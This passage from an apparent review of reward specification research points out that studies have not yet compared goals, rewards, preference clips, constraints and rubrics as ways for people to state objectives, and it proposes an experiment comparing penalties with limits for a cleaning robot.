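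### Comparisons still to make

Rani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier study comparing how well people use different forms of objective, and their own study covers goals and rewards. The delivery game study compared two theories of how people choose between clips, but didn't test whether choosing between clips works better than writing a reward. Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines might help people avoid mistakes by giving them more structure, but they didn't test this with their participants.

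None of these studies asked people to write constraints, temporal logic formulas or rubrics. Other studies may have, but finding out would require a systematic search of the literature, including work on human–robot interaction and formal specification.

Constraints may help because a limit such as 0.1 broken vases per shift already applies to a total, so designers don't have to work out how scores for single moments will add up. But they might make other mistakes, such as choosing a limit that no policy can meet. To test this directly, researchers could give people the same cleaning task, ask half of them for a penalty and half for a limit, and compare what the trained robots do.
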